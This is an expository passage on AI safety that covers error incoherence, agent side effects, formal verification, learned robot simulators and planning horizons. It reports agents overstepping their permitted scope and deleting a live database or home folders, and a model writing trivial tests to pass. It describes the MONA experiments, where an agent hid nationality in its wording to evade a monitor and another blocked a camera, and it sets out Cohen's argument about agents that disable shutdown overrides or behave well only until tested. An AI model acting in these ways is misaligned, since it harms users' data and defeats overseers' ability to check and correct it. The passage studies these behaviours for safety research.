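$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-t)^2\big] = (m-t)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(X-m)^2\big]$$

The left-hand side is the average squared error. On the right, $(m-t)^2$ is the squared bias, which measures how far the average run is from the correct result, and the last term is the variance, which measures how much the runs differ from each other. The equation follows from writing $X-t$ as $(X-m)+(m-t)$, squaring it and taking the average. The cross term disappears because the deviations $X-m$ average to zero.

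The reservoir needs 15 million cubic metres of spare room for the great storm. An agent that always leaves 6 million has a squared bias of 81 and a variance of 0. An agent that leaves 6 million half the time and 24 million the other half is right on average, so its squared bias is 0, but its variance is 81. Both have an average squared error of 81, but the first floods the valley in every great storm, while the second floods it in half of them, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

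Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. They compare consistent errors to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and random errors to industrial accidents. For example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Their firmest result is that the models' errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained the result by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more random.

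The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty, but their remaining errors were less random on easy questions and, if anything, more random on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance (random error), so they learned the correct goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

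Critics objected that incoherence measures the share of errors that are random, not the number of errors. A powerful model that errs once in a million runs would count as completely incoherent if its few errors were random, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. They also argued that the paper's summary gave too much weight to a few cases. In most of the experiments, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones, and often less incoherent. Hägele and colleagues have since revised the summary, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent and distinguishes the type of error from its rate.

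Another criticism is that the result on longer reasoning may come from the questions rather than the models. For some questions, a short argument can support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support several, so long attempts would produce more varied errors whichever model answered. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

For side effects, the most important objection is that a consistent error need not come from a wrong goal. The agent that always leaves 6 million cubic metres may have the goal of preventing floods, but its simulator has never produced a great storm. The small models in the experiments were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. Bias is therefore equally compatible with both views.

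Hägele and colleagues also concede a point that favours the second view. They believe the objectives in their tasks were sound, but if a training objective leaves something out, the bias from that omission stays while the rest of the error shrinks. Harm would then become rarer and more systematic as models improve. For example, if the omission contributes 1 to the squared error and random mistakes contribute 9, the error is 90% random. If a better model reduces the random part to 0.1, the total falls from 10 to 1.1, but 91% of what is left comes from the omission.

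Tests of side effects offer some evidence of systematic harm. Chen and colleagues found each harm in a run of an older model. Many of these could have been random slips, in which case a different model should seldom repeat them. But each of the four newer models, which came from two companies, caused the designated harm in more than half of the tasks. Similarly, four of the eleven models in SABENCH added the same unrequested comment to the same ticket. Such harm seems to come from a shared way of reading requests. The evidence covers only requests designed to bring out this harm, so random slips may still account for most harm in ordinary work.

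### When agents are given more to do

Total harm can rise even if harm per task falls steadily. The total depends on how many tasks people give to agents, how often those tasks lead to harm, and how severe the harm is. If the rate of harm halves while the number of tasks triples, and severity stays the same, total harm rises by half.

As a small example, Ji and colleagues ran two of the models in their experiment, DeepSeek-v4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in the same software.

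| Per 1,000 instructions | DeepSeek-v4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 368 | 198 |
| Overstepped | 463 | 279 |
| Share of these actions that overstepped | 56% | 58% |

DeepSeek was slightly less likely than Haiku to overstep each time it acted, but it overstepped 66% more in total because it acted on most instructions, while Haiku often stopped to ask. A company that chose its agent by the number of tasks completed would have picked DeepSeek despite its higher total of oversteps.

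Longer tasks can cancel out an improvement in the same way. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors per step but its owner gives it tasks ten times as long, each task will contain as many errors as before. The harm will also stay the same if harmful errors become rarer at the same rate as other errors. You can't tell from the success rate whether they do, as the deleted experiment in Rahman and colleagues' study showed.

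Each error can also do more damage as people trust agents with more important systems. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, agents made changes beyond the permitted scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the task concerned things like code, builds or releases. They did so in 60% of runs on tasks that controlled live traffic and deployments, and in 77% on infrastructure tasks. Services share the controls for such systems, so a change meant for one service easily affects others.

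After the release of GPT-5.6, The Decoder reported that the model had deleted users' home folders in a handful of cases. It was trying to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that specifies where the user's home folder is, but deleted the home folder instead. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake" and said it was extremely rare. The model's level of access also mattered, because these users had given it full access to their computers and turned off the sandbox, the barrier that keeps an agent away from the rest of the computer.

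## Can a test in simulation show that a plan is safe?

Users who turn off the sandbox find out what an agent's command does by letting it run on their own files. One precaution is to try the plan first where mistakes do no harm, which for an agent that acts in the physical world usually means a simulator. The reservoir company could test a release schedule over ten thousand simulated seasons overnight, including storms larger than any on record, without flooding any streets. Real trials are much slower. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of one robot policy that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts. Other trials are too dangerous to run, such as testing what a household robot does with a knife when a child reaches for it.

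A simulator is itself a world model, so it can be wrong too. If the company tests the schedule in the simulator that the agent planned with, the schedule will pass, because the agent chose the one that looked best there. A useful test needs a model with different errors, or some argument that the errors don't matter.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Ten thousand seasons are still only a sample of the possible ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed replacing the sample with a proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the co-authors, summarises the design. The AI sends its proposed actions to a verifier, a program that uses a mathematical model of the AI's surroundings and a safety specification, which states what results are acceptable. The actions go ahead only if the verifier can prove that they meet the specification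 in the model.

The proof can concern probabilities. Engineers who don't know which model is right can also supply a whole set of candidates, $\mathcal{M}$. A typical result would be

$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}$$

where δ is the risk that people have agreed to accept. If the real river behaves like any model in the set, the bound holds for the real river too, even in seasons that nobody simulated. It also holds whatever the agent was thinking. The agent that misread 6 feet as 6 metres would have failed the check, provided that the engineers had entered the limit correctly.

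If the real river behaves like none of the models, the guarantee can weaken quickly. Suppose that the closest model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability at each step, which is the measure of error in the simulation lemma. The model and reality can then stay in agreement for $T$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, so

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(\text{harm within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

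An agent that sets the gates every hour takes 8,760 steps a year. If δ is one in a million and ε is one in ten thousand, the right-hand side is 58%. To keep the limit at two in a million, ε could be no more than about one in nine billion for each hour. This is a worst case. Most errors in a river model have nothing to do with floods, but engineers would have to show that separately from the proof.

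### Effects outside the model

The reservoir agent's original schedule would have passed a test in simulation. It leaves room for the worst storm in the simulator, so a verifier could correctly prove that no water ever reaches the spillway in the model. That proof wouldn't cover a worse storm, and it wouldn't show that the fish are safe. If the model has no variable for the riverbed below the dam, engineers can't write a specification that covers it. More computation doesn't fix these gaps, just as it doesn't fix blind spots in training.

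Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that existing proofs have the same limits. Engineers used the tool PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They obtained a guarantee against bugs in the code, but not against a defective transistor or a failed landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, programming failures make up about a fifth of the risk to a Mars mission, so perfect code would still leave about four fifths of it.

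Dickson expects living things to be far harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that the proposals are for something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, but a list of pathogens is also an incomplete specification.

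Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the design only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

In reply, the co-author accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model needs to be true rather than exact. It can allow for everything that might happen and also for some things that can't. Specialists call this a sound over-approximation. At the reservoir, instead of predicting storms, engineers could state only that no storm will bring more than 25 million cubic metres of water in two days. The turbines can pass 5 million in that time, so the verifier would reject any schedule that left room for less than 20 million. The storm of 20 million would then do no damage,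 even though nobody had predicted it.

The company generates less electricity as a result, and somebody still has to choose the limit of 25 million. If a storm brings 30 million, the valley floods despite a valid proof. If the engineers cautiously assume 200 million, no schedule can be proven safe, because the whole reservoir holds only 100 million. So stating uncertainty works when people know a limit that is reliable and tight enough to be useful. They often know such a limit for temperatures and loads, but rarely for the ways a customer might use a chatbot's answer.

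The reply adds a second safeguard, a monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows and hands control to a simpler, more cautious program when the two disagree. The verifier then has to prove only that the cautious program could still rescue the system after the agent's next step or two, rather than that the agent will always keep it safe. This helps when the cautious program can rescue the system quickly. At the reservoir, the gauges show the size of a storm too late to make room for it, so the verifier would have to require that room in advance, and it would again depend on the assumed limit.

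### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into *Safeguarded AI*, a programme based on these ideas. ARIA originally planned to show AI controlling physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed its plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, explains that he stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI systems to use the tools, because frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, though projects from the first round continue, and moved the programme's main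 demonstrations to cybersecurity. Ammann, the new director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million once intended for machine learning now funds tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. The programme ends in 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model the physical world, so the change doesn't settle the argument with Dickson. But it moves the work to software, where the critics' objection is weakest, because people wrote the software and can model it almost exactly. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. She notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications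 and assumptions, which people will have to read carefully. For example, it may soon take very little effort to prove that a schedule never floods the town, but a hydrologist will still have to check the figure of 25 million.

### Ranking robots in learned simulators

Most developers who test robots in simulation want to find out which version of a policy works better, not to prove that it is safe. Since 2025, they have increasingly used learned simulators, which generate video of what the robot's cameras would show after each action.

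Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared such a simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. Eight versions of a policy attempted five kinds of task, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. The researchers then changed the scenes. For the best version, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to handle would matter most, a new background less, and stray soft toys least. Across these changes, its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones.

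Other studies found similar agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each compared over 90 sessions. That test was relatively easy because the simulator only had to predict the results of each policy's sequence of actions, and the policy never had to react to a wrong picture. *RoboWorld* (2026) let eight policies react to generated pictures, and its ranking still closely matched a leaderboard based on real trials. The match improved with more simulated trials.

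A simulator's predicted success rates can correlate highly with the real rates and still be wrong. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of real attempts and a simulator predicts 45%, 40% and 35%, the correlation is a perfect 1. *GSWorld* (2025), which tested two policies in a physics simulator with photorealistic images, shows the difference between correlation and accuracy on real data.

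| Task | First policy, real | First policy, simulated | Second policy, real | Second policy, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
| Stack cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange cans | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |

The simulator ranked the better policy higher in all three tasks where the two policies differed. But it underestimated success every time, by 6 to 20 percentage points, so adding a fixed amount would not correct its figures. Simulators can also overestimate success. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong positive correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, with the simulated scores slightly higher.

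These comparisons mostly involved ordinary policies doing familiar things. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. The optimizer's curse adds to this risk when a developer tries a thousand versions in a simulator and keeps the one that scores best.

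The survey lists GAIA-3, a learned model of driving, among the models whose developers propose using them to evaluate policies. Another system, OmniDreams, generates only what the car's sensors would detect and leaves traffic and physics to a conventional simulator. The learned part therefore doesn't determine what happens in a collision, where an invented outcome would matter most, but a test would still depend on how the conventional simulator models other drivers' behavior.

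### Simulators that expect success

An overly optimistic simulator is a greater safety risk than an overly pessimistic one, which is only inconvenient. Learned simulators tend to be too optimistic because their training videos mostly show robots succeeding. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a real robot that failed to lift a milk carton. Given the same task, the simulator produced a flawless video of the carton rising into the air.

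This kind of optimism also makes policies harder to rank. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared learned simulators with a conventional one and found that two of the learned ones overestimated success, especially for the weaker policies, which therefore looked nearly as good as the better ones.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven simulators in *WorldFailBench* to see whether those that predict how often a policy fails also predict how it fails. In one example, the real robot dropped the cloth while collecting laundry, but the simulated robot tried to pick up the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, so their success rates would match, but an engineer who trusted the simulation would try to fix the robot's planning when the problem was its grip. On one set of two-armed tasks, the simulators' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points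 on average.

In the last test, Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes in a scene, such as moving the basket, that made a policy's success rate drop sharply. The learned simulators underestimated the drop in 95.2% of cases on the two-armed tasks. This test matters most for side effects because accidents often begin with such small changes, and the simulators are least reliable at predicting their effects. The test used a conventional simulator as its reference, though, so the size of the error against real robots could differ.

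Training a simulator on more failures only partly corrects its optimism. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that adding examples of recent failures reduced a simulator's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but also made it less likely to predict success for actions that really worked. Reducing optimism is not enough, because a simulator that predicts failure for every action can't show which plans would work. The study's evidence from real hardware covers two objects and one robot.

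Engineers also can't judge a simulator by how good its videos look. Ma and colleagues analysed 324,000 short simulated segments, joined them into longer runs and compared these with real ones. People scored each run on whether it predicted the right outcome and looked realistic. Simulators with steadier backgrounds tended to score worse (the correlation was −0.45), because a simulator can keep the background steady by showing a still picture and ignoring the robot. Many that produced convincing short clips also drifted over 40 seconds, as objects changed identity and small errors accumulated.

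### Better predictions and worse plans

Measuring how accurately simulators predict the next moment is not always a reliable way to choose a trustworthy one. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) describes a case where it fails. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel, a published system that learns a compact world model from video, and tested it on its simplest task, navigating a dot between two rooms joined by a door.

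The test compared three trained copies of the model, including the one released by its developers. Their errors in predicting a single step differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate copies planned better when the goal was 25 frames away. But when it was 100 frames away and the planner had 150 steps, the least accurate copy reached the goal in 80% of attempts, while the other two reached it in 14% and 26%. On average, these two copies finished further from the goal than an agent that moved at random.

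Three copies can be ranked in only six orders, so chance alone would produce any particular order about one time in six. Singh also trained each of the new copies only once, on one toy task. The result shows that accuracy over one step doesn't guarantee good long plans, but not that accuracy usually fails to help.

Singh also found that a test's result can depend heavily on how the test defines the goal. With the same model and planner on the same fifty episodes, changing only that definition lowered success from 84% to 8%. The paper and the published code for LeWorldModel gave different distances to the goal, and only the code's version came close to the reported result. Readers need to know such details to interpret a report that an agent passed 84% of its tests in simulation.

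### Simulated tools and simulated users

Developers of language-model agents face a similar problem. If they use a real patient's record to test whether an agent checks a dose before changing it, a mistake could harm the patient. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues built in 2023, avoids using real tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) describes how it works. The agent receives a request, such as freeing as much disk space as possible, and a description of the tools it can use. When it issues a command, a second language model writes the output the tool would have returned. The agent reads this output and chooses its next command. At the end, a third model reads the whole record and a list of the task's risks, then scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

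The method can reveal habits that don't depend on exact replies. Plaut tested 19 open-weight models and found that they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The experiments on vague instructions described earlier showed much the same habit.

Plaut also found that the scores hardly depended on which model imitated the tools, as long as it was reasonably capable. The results were therefore not due to the quirks of one model, but models trained on similar text can produce the same wrong reply. In the PocketOS case, a model imitating the hosting company would probably have refused a deletion request made with a token meant for managing web addresses. The agent would then have passed a simulated test of the same situation in which it destroyed the real database.

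In software, an agent can be tested on an exact copy of the system, which is a better test than physical systems allow. But the copy must be isolated from the live system. The PocketOS agent was working in a staging copy, and its command still reached the live system.

Simulated users have similar strengths and weaknesses. Liang and colleagues tested shopping chatbots with both simulated and real shoppers, which allows a rough comparison. The simulation identified the better chatbot but understated the true utility of both by at least 0.25. The real shoppers faced only ten of the scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

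### What a clean record is worth

The evidence is strongest for using simulation to find faults. Google DeepMind's researchers generated scenes with hidden dangers, used another AI model to filter out unsuitable ones, and ran their robot policy in simulated versions of the rest. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the lid. The researchers then rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same. One careful real trial is enough to confirm a fault found this way. The simulation sometimes included objects that should not have been there, so a fault may also be a simulation error, but checking it takes the developer only a few hours.

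Ranking policies in simulation needs more care, because the studies support it only for policies that resemble the ones used to check the simulator, on short tasks, with many trials. The studies also ranked policies by success, and a ranking by side effects could be quite different. The office agents that succeeded equally often overstepped at very different rates.

A test without any accidents tells an engineer surprisingly little, even on real robots. If an agent does harm in a share $p$ of its runs, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

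$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 1,600 real trials without an accident would still be compatible with harm in about 0.19% of runs. For a fleet that performs a million tasks a day, that is up to 1,900 accidents daily. Ruling out anything above one in a million would take three million clean runs. A simulator can supply those in a few days, but then the limit applies to the simulator. If it contains no frozen ground or no unexpectedly powerful token, three million runs reveal no more about that danger than three.

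Certification is therefore justified only where people can defend the model on other grounds. The reservoir company could certify the program that closes the gates when the float switch trips, because it can inspect every line of its code. It could also certify that a schedule is safe in any storm of up to 25 million cubic metres. But it will have to use rainfall records to judge whether a larger storm will come, and decide without a proof how much spare room to leave.

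## Is it safer for an AI to plan over a shorter time?

An agent can rely less on a doubtful world model by planning over a shorter time. The reservoir agent can forecast tomorrow's water level well, but its forecast for next spring may be little better than a guess. A shorter horizon also leaves less room for schemes that the agent's supervisors can't follow. But an agent that looks only one season ahead will let the reservoir fill with silt, so researchers disagree about whether a shorter horizon is safer.

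### When a shorter plan works better

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with an inaccurate model can get better results by planning over a shorter time than the one people care about. They use two discount factors. People judge the results with γ, while the agent plans with $g$, which may be smaller. The agent learns its world model from data, finds the policy that looks best in that model at $g$, and carries it out in the real environment. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

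$$\frac{\gamma-g}{(1-\gamma)(1-g)}\,R \;+\; \frac{2R}{(1-g)^2}\,e$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward per step. The bound holds with a probability that the engineer can choose, such as 95%.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it is zero when $g$ equals γ. The second is the loss from model error. The estimation factor $e$ shrinks as the agent collects more data, but the bound divides it by $(1-g)^2$, the same square that appears in the simulation lemma. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the number of policies the agent chooses among stays fixed.

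| Planning factor $g$ | Loss from ignoring later rewards | Bound with $e$ = 0.01 | Bound with $e$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 92 | 90.2 |
| 0.96 | 75 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 200 | 20 |

With the less accurate model, the bound is lowest at a factor of 0.96. The bound of 200 at 0.99 is uninformative, because even an agent that earns nothing loses only 100. With the more accurate model, the agent does best to plan with the true factor of 0.99.

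The pattern is easier to see with $h = 1/(1-g)$, which is roughly the number of steps that count. The bound then becomes

$$100 - h + 2e\,h^2$$

Each extra planning step recovers one unit of reward that the agent would otherwise ignore, but the possible loss from model error grows with the square of the horizon $h$. The sum of the ignored reward and this possible loss is smallest at $h = 1/(4e)$, which is 25 steps for $e = 0.01$. For $e = 0.001$ it would be 250 steps, but only 100 steps matter, so the agent should plan over all 100.

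The number of candidate policies also depends on $g$. At $g = 0$, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in predicting what happens next can't mislead it. As $g$ rises, more policies can look best in some possible model, which gives the agent more chances to pick one that only fits chance patterns in its data. Treating the number of policies as fixed therefore understates the advantage of a short horizon.

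The bound is too conservative to be useful for setting a real agent's horizon. In an environment with ten states, two actions and all 1,024 possible policies, an agent would need about 68,000 observations of each action in each state to bring $e$ down to 0.01. Jiang and colleagues found the same trade-off with far less data. They generated 1,000 random environments of that size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. With γ at 0.99, the best discount factor for planning averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. That range corresponds to a horizon of two or three steps, compared with a hundred for γ.

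The right horizon can change as an agent learns. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that meets a series of similar tasks. The agent improved its model by combining data from earlier tasks, and could then plan further ahead. The right horizon can also vary from state to state. Xiao and colleagues, whose maze contained one room that the model got entirely wrong, set the horizon for each state according to how fast the model's errors accumulate around it.

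None of this shows that a short horizon is safer. In Jiang's random environments, each action led by chance to one of five states, so an action probably had little influence on where the agent would be a few steps later, and planning far ahead helped little. Silt is the opposite case. Even with a perfect model, how much reward an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on how rewards and events are arranged in time, which Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. The bound also covers only what the objective counts, so a better horizon does not protect the fish, which the objective leaves out.

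### Training that removes the reason to scheme

The safety case for short horizons is that they can stop an agent from learning to score well in ways its supervisors would reject if they understood them. Many such strategies need an early step, such as blocking a sensor, that increases reward only later. If training never credits the early step with that later reward, it gives the agent no reason to take the step.

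Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a training method on this idea, which they describe in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts discounted later rewards, but MONA trains an agent to maximise only

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)$$

Here $r_I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $r_A$ is an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may think decades ahead, but has to predict the action's results without seeing them. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if every step makes sense to the overseer.

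At the reservoir, MONA would remove the agent's reason to close the side channel that feeds the wetland. Ordinary training with a forty-year horizon would reward each closure for the extra electricity it produces decades later. Under MONA, the reward would depend on this month's output, which a closure slightly lowers, and on the engineer's opinion of the closure. An engineer who saw no benefit would not approve it.

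Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then wrote programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

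In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the rewrite praised her low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the rewrite warned that her expenses left "very little disposable income". The monitor rarely penalised this agent. Changing the nationalities on the applications made its decisions much less accurate, but had no such effect on the MONA agent's decisions.

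The last setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into the hole, and the run ended when the camera recorded it. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box so that they could score twice. The fully short-sighted agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended. Between these extremes, planning further ahead made blocking the camera more common, but it also helped the agent finish the task when the overseer's approval was unreliable.

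These are small demonstrations. The two language-model settings lasted only two steps each, and in the programming one the researchers had instructed the model to write bad code so that training had something to improve. But the rewards were identical, so the difference in behaviour must come from how far ahead training counted future rewards.

The method stops working if the overseer judges by results. In one experiment, a simulation replaced the overseer's prediction. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the outcome determined the approval the agent received. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to the tone.

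This result conflicts with RLHS, which rates a chatbot's advice only after a simulated outcome. Each method addresses a problem that the other misses. MONA does nothing to stop a chatbot from misleading a customer in a single answer. Rating by outcomes can catch that trick, but it also rewards any route to a good-looking outcome, including one that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues would use prediction to rate future systems that exceed human abilities, and would leave flattery and other one-step tricks to other methods.

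MONA also gives up good strategies that people don't understand. When the program AlphaGo played the Go master Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have been unlikely to approve it. Rejecting such a move in Go would bring no benefit, because winning is the whole objective. But at a power company, a baffling decision may be brilliant or may exploit a gap in the objective, and the engineers may not be able to tell which.

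Each step must also be small enough for an overseer to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with one command, so a method that targets multi-step schemes would not have addressed it. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they expected people to notice and correct those systems' tricks. They recommended better monitoring first, but warned that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade it, as the loan agent did.

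### A proposed ban on long-term planners

Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two co-authors argued in *Science* in 2024 that the law should limit how far ahead the most capable agents plan. According to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by Cohen's research centre, CHAI, they would ban developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources for building them.

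The proposal defines such an agent as any algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long time, according to the Center for AI Policy's interview with Cohen. Cohen argued that a very advanced agent trained on reward will be extremely good at getting it. To get as much reward as possible, the agent has to remove whatever might interrupt the supply, and the people who can switch it off are an obvious threat.

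The horizon matters to this argument because removing a threat usually lowers reward now and raises it gradually later. Suppose the engineers' interventions reduce the reservoir agent's reward by a tenth every day, and disabling their override would make it lose five days' reward at once. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the later gains are worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 days' reward, so the agent leaves the override alone. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 days' reward, so the agent disables it.

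Cohen doubts that testing can settle whether such an agent is safe. An agent given a real opportunity to escape may take it, and one that recognises a fake opportunity has good reason to behave well until a real one comes. Years of successful tests on agents that people can fool would then be irrelevant to the first agent that recognises the test. He would therefore keep the ban until researchers know how to make these agents safe.

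He has also proposed an alternative called Boxed Myopic AI. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. It may understand how its advice will change the world outside, but it gains nothing from those changes. Many businesses would find such an agent inconvenient because it couldn't deal with customers or markets continuously.

The argument depends on the agent being able to take control and actually choosing its actions to maximise reward. Cohen described the chatbots of the time as weak reinforcement learners that got most of their ability from imitating human text, and he thinks imitation is much safer. That is less reassuring now that developers are increasingly training language models with rewards over many steps, as Farquhar and colleagues noted in 2025. Cohen also accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless,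 or even "magnificent". A reservoir agent with a forty-year horizon would fit his definition of a long-term planner, but the ban would cover it only if it was also capable enough to thwart human control.

### Mistakes from not looking ahead

Agents that look only at the next step also make mistakes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these mistakes in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using agents that answered questions by following links through a database of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The database showed where every link led, so the mistakes did not come from prediction errors. The researchers looked for traps, meaning links that scored best at the first step but led to poor results later.

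The study compared four ways of choosing a link. The simplest agent took the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept several paths open but ranked them by the same immediate scores. Lookahead simulated a short way along each path before choosing. FLARE, the study's own method, simulated about three steps, used the results to revise its estimate of the first step, took only that step and then planned again.

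| Method | Chose the trap first | Recovered after an error | Average step of the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 1.6 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 2.8 |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 3.2 |

Looking a few steps ahead helped the agents avoid traps, but keeping more paths open didn't. All the methods did equally well when they were forced to start with the right link, and all of them failed when they were forced to start with the trap.

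These mistakes were irreversible only in the sense that the agents seldom recovered from them, and nobody lost any data. The study also involved no prediction errors, and in that case the Jiang bound gives no reason to shorten a plan. The study is good evidence for looking three steps ahead instead of one, but not for or against looking forty years ahead.

The reason to look forty years ahead is that some harm arrives late, and an agent that ignores late consequences has no reason to prevent them, even though it has no reason to cause them either. Some distant forecasts also remain useful. The Jiang bound allows for errors that compound, as they do when a robot's predicted position drifts a little further from its real one at every step, but an error in the yearly silt estimate adds up without compounding. If the engineers' estimate of half a million cubic metres a year is wrong by a fifth,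 the reservoir will hold between 16 and 24 million cubic metres of mud after forty years instead of 20 million, and flushing will be worth considering either way.

### Planning again after every step

Planning agents usually carry out only one step before planning again. This stops errors in the old predictions from accumulating and lets the agent look further ahead without committing to distant forecasts.

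Wang and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. An agent that chose one step at a time without search succeeded in 61.3% of tasks. An agent that searched ahead and committed to its whole plan succeeded in 73.5%, and FLARE, which replanned after every step, succeeded in 77.8%. FLARE also has other features that save computation, so replanning may not explain all of its 4.3-point gain over the agent that committed to its plan.

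*HaM-World* (2026) describes a learned world model for simulated robots. Its planner looks six steps ahead, takes one step and plans again. The model's average error over predictions of three, five and seven steps on four tasks was 1.82, compared with 4.02 for TD-MPC2, an established system. This comparison is rough because each system's error is in the units of its own internal description of the robot. The growth of the error is more informative. On every task, HaM-World's error more than doubled between the third and seventh steps, and at 20 steps the model was no longer the most accurate on any of the four.

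Because the planner replanned often, it didn't need those distant predictions. Extending its horizon past a point somewhere between 6 and 14 steps lowered its results on three of the four tasks, while each decision took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. This fits the trade-off Jiang and colleagues found, though this planner's model is far more complicated.

Yet the planner is less short-sighted than six steps suggests. It scores each candidate plan by

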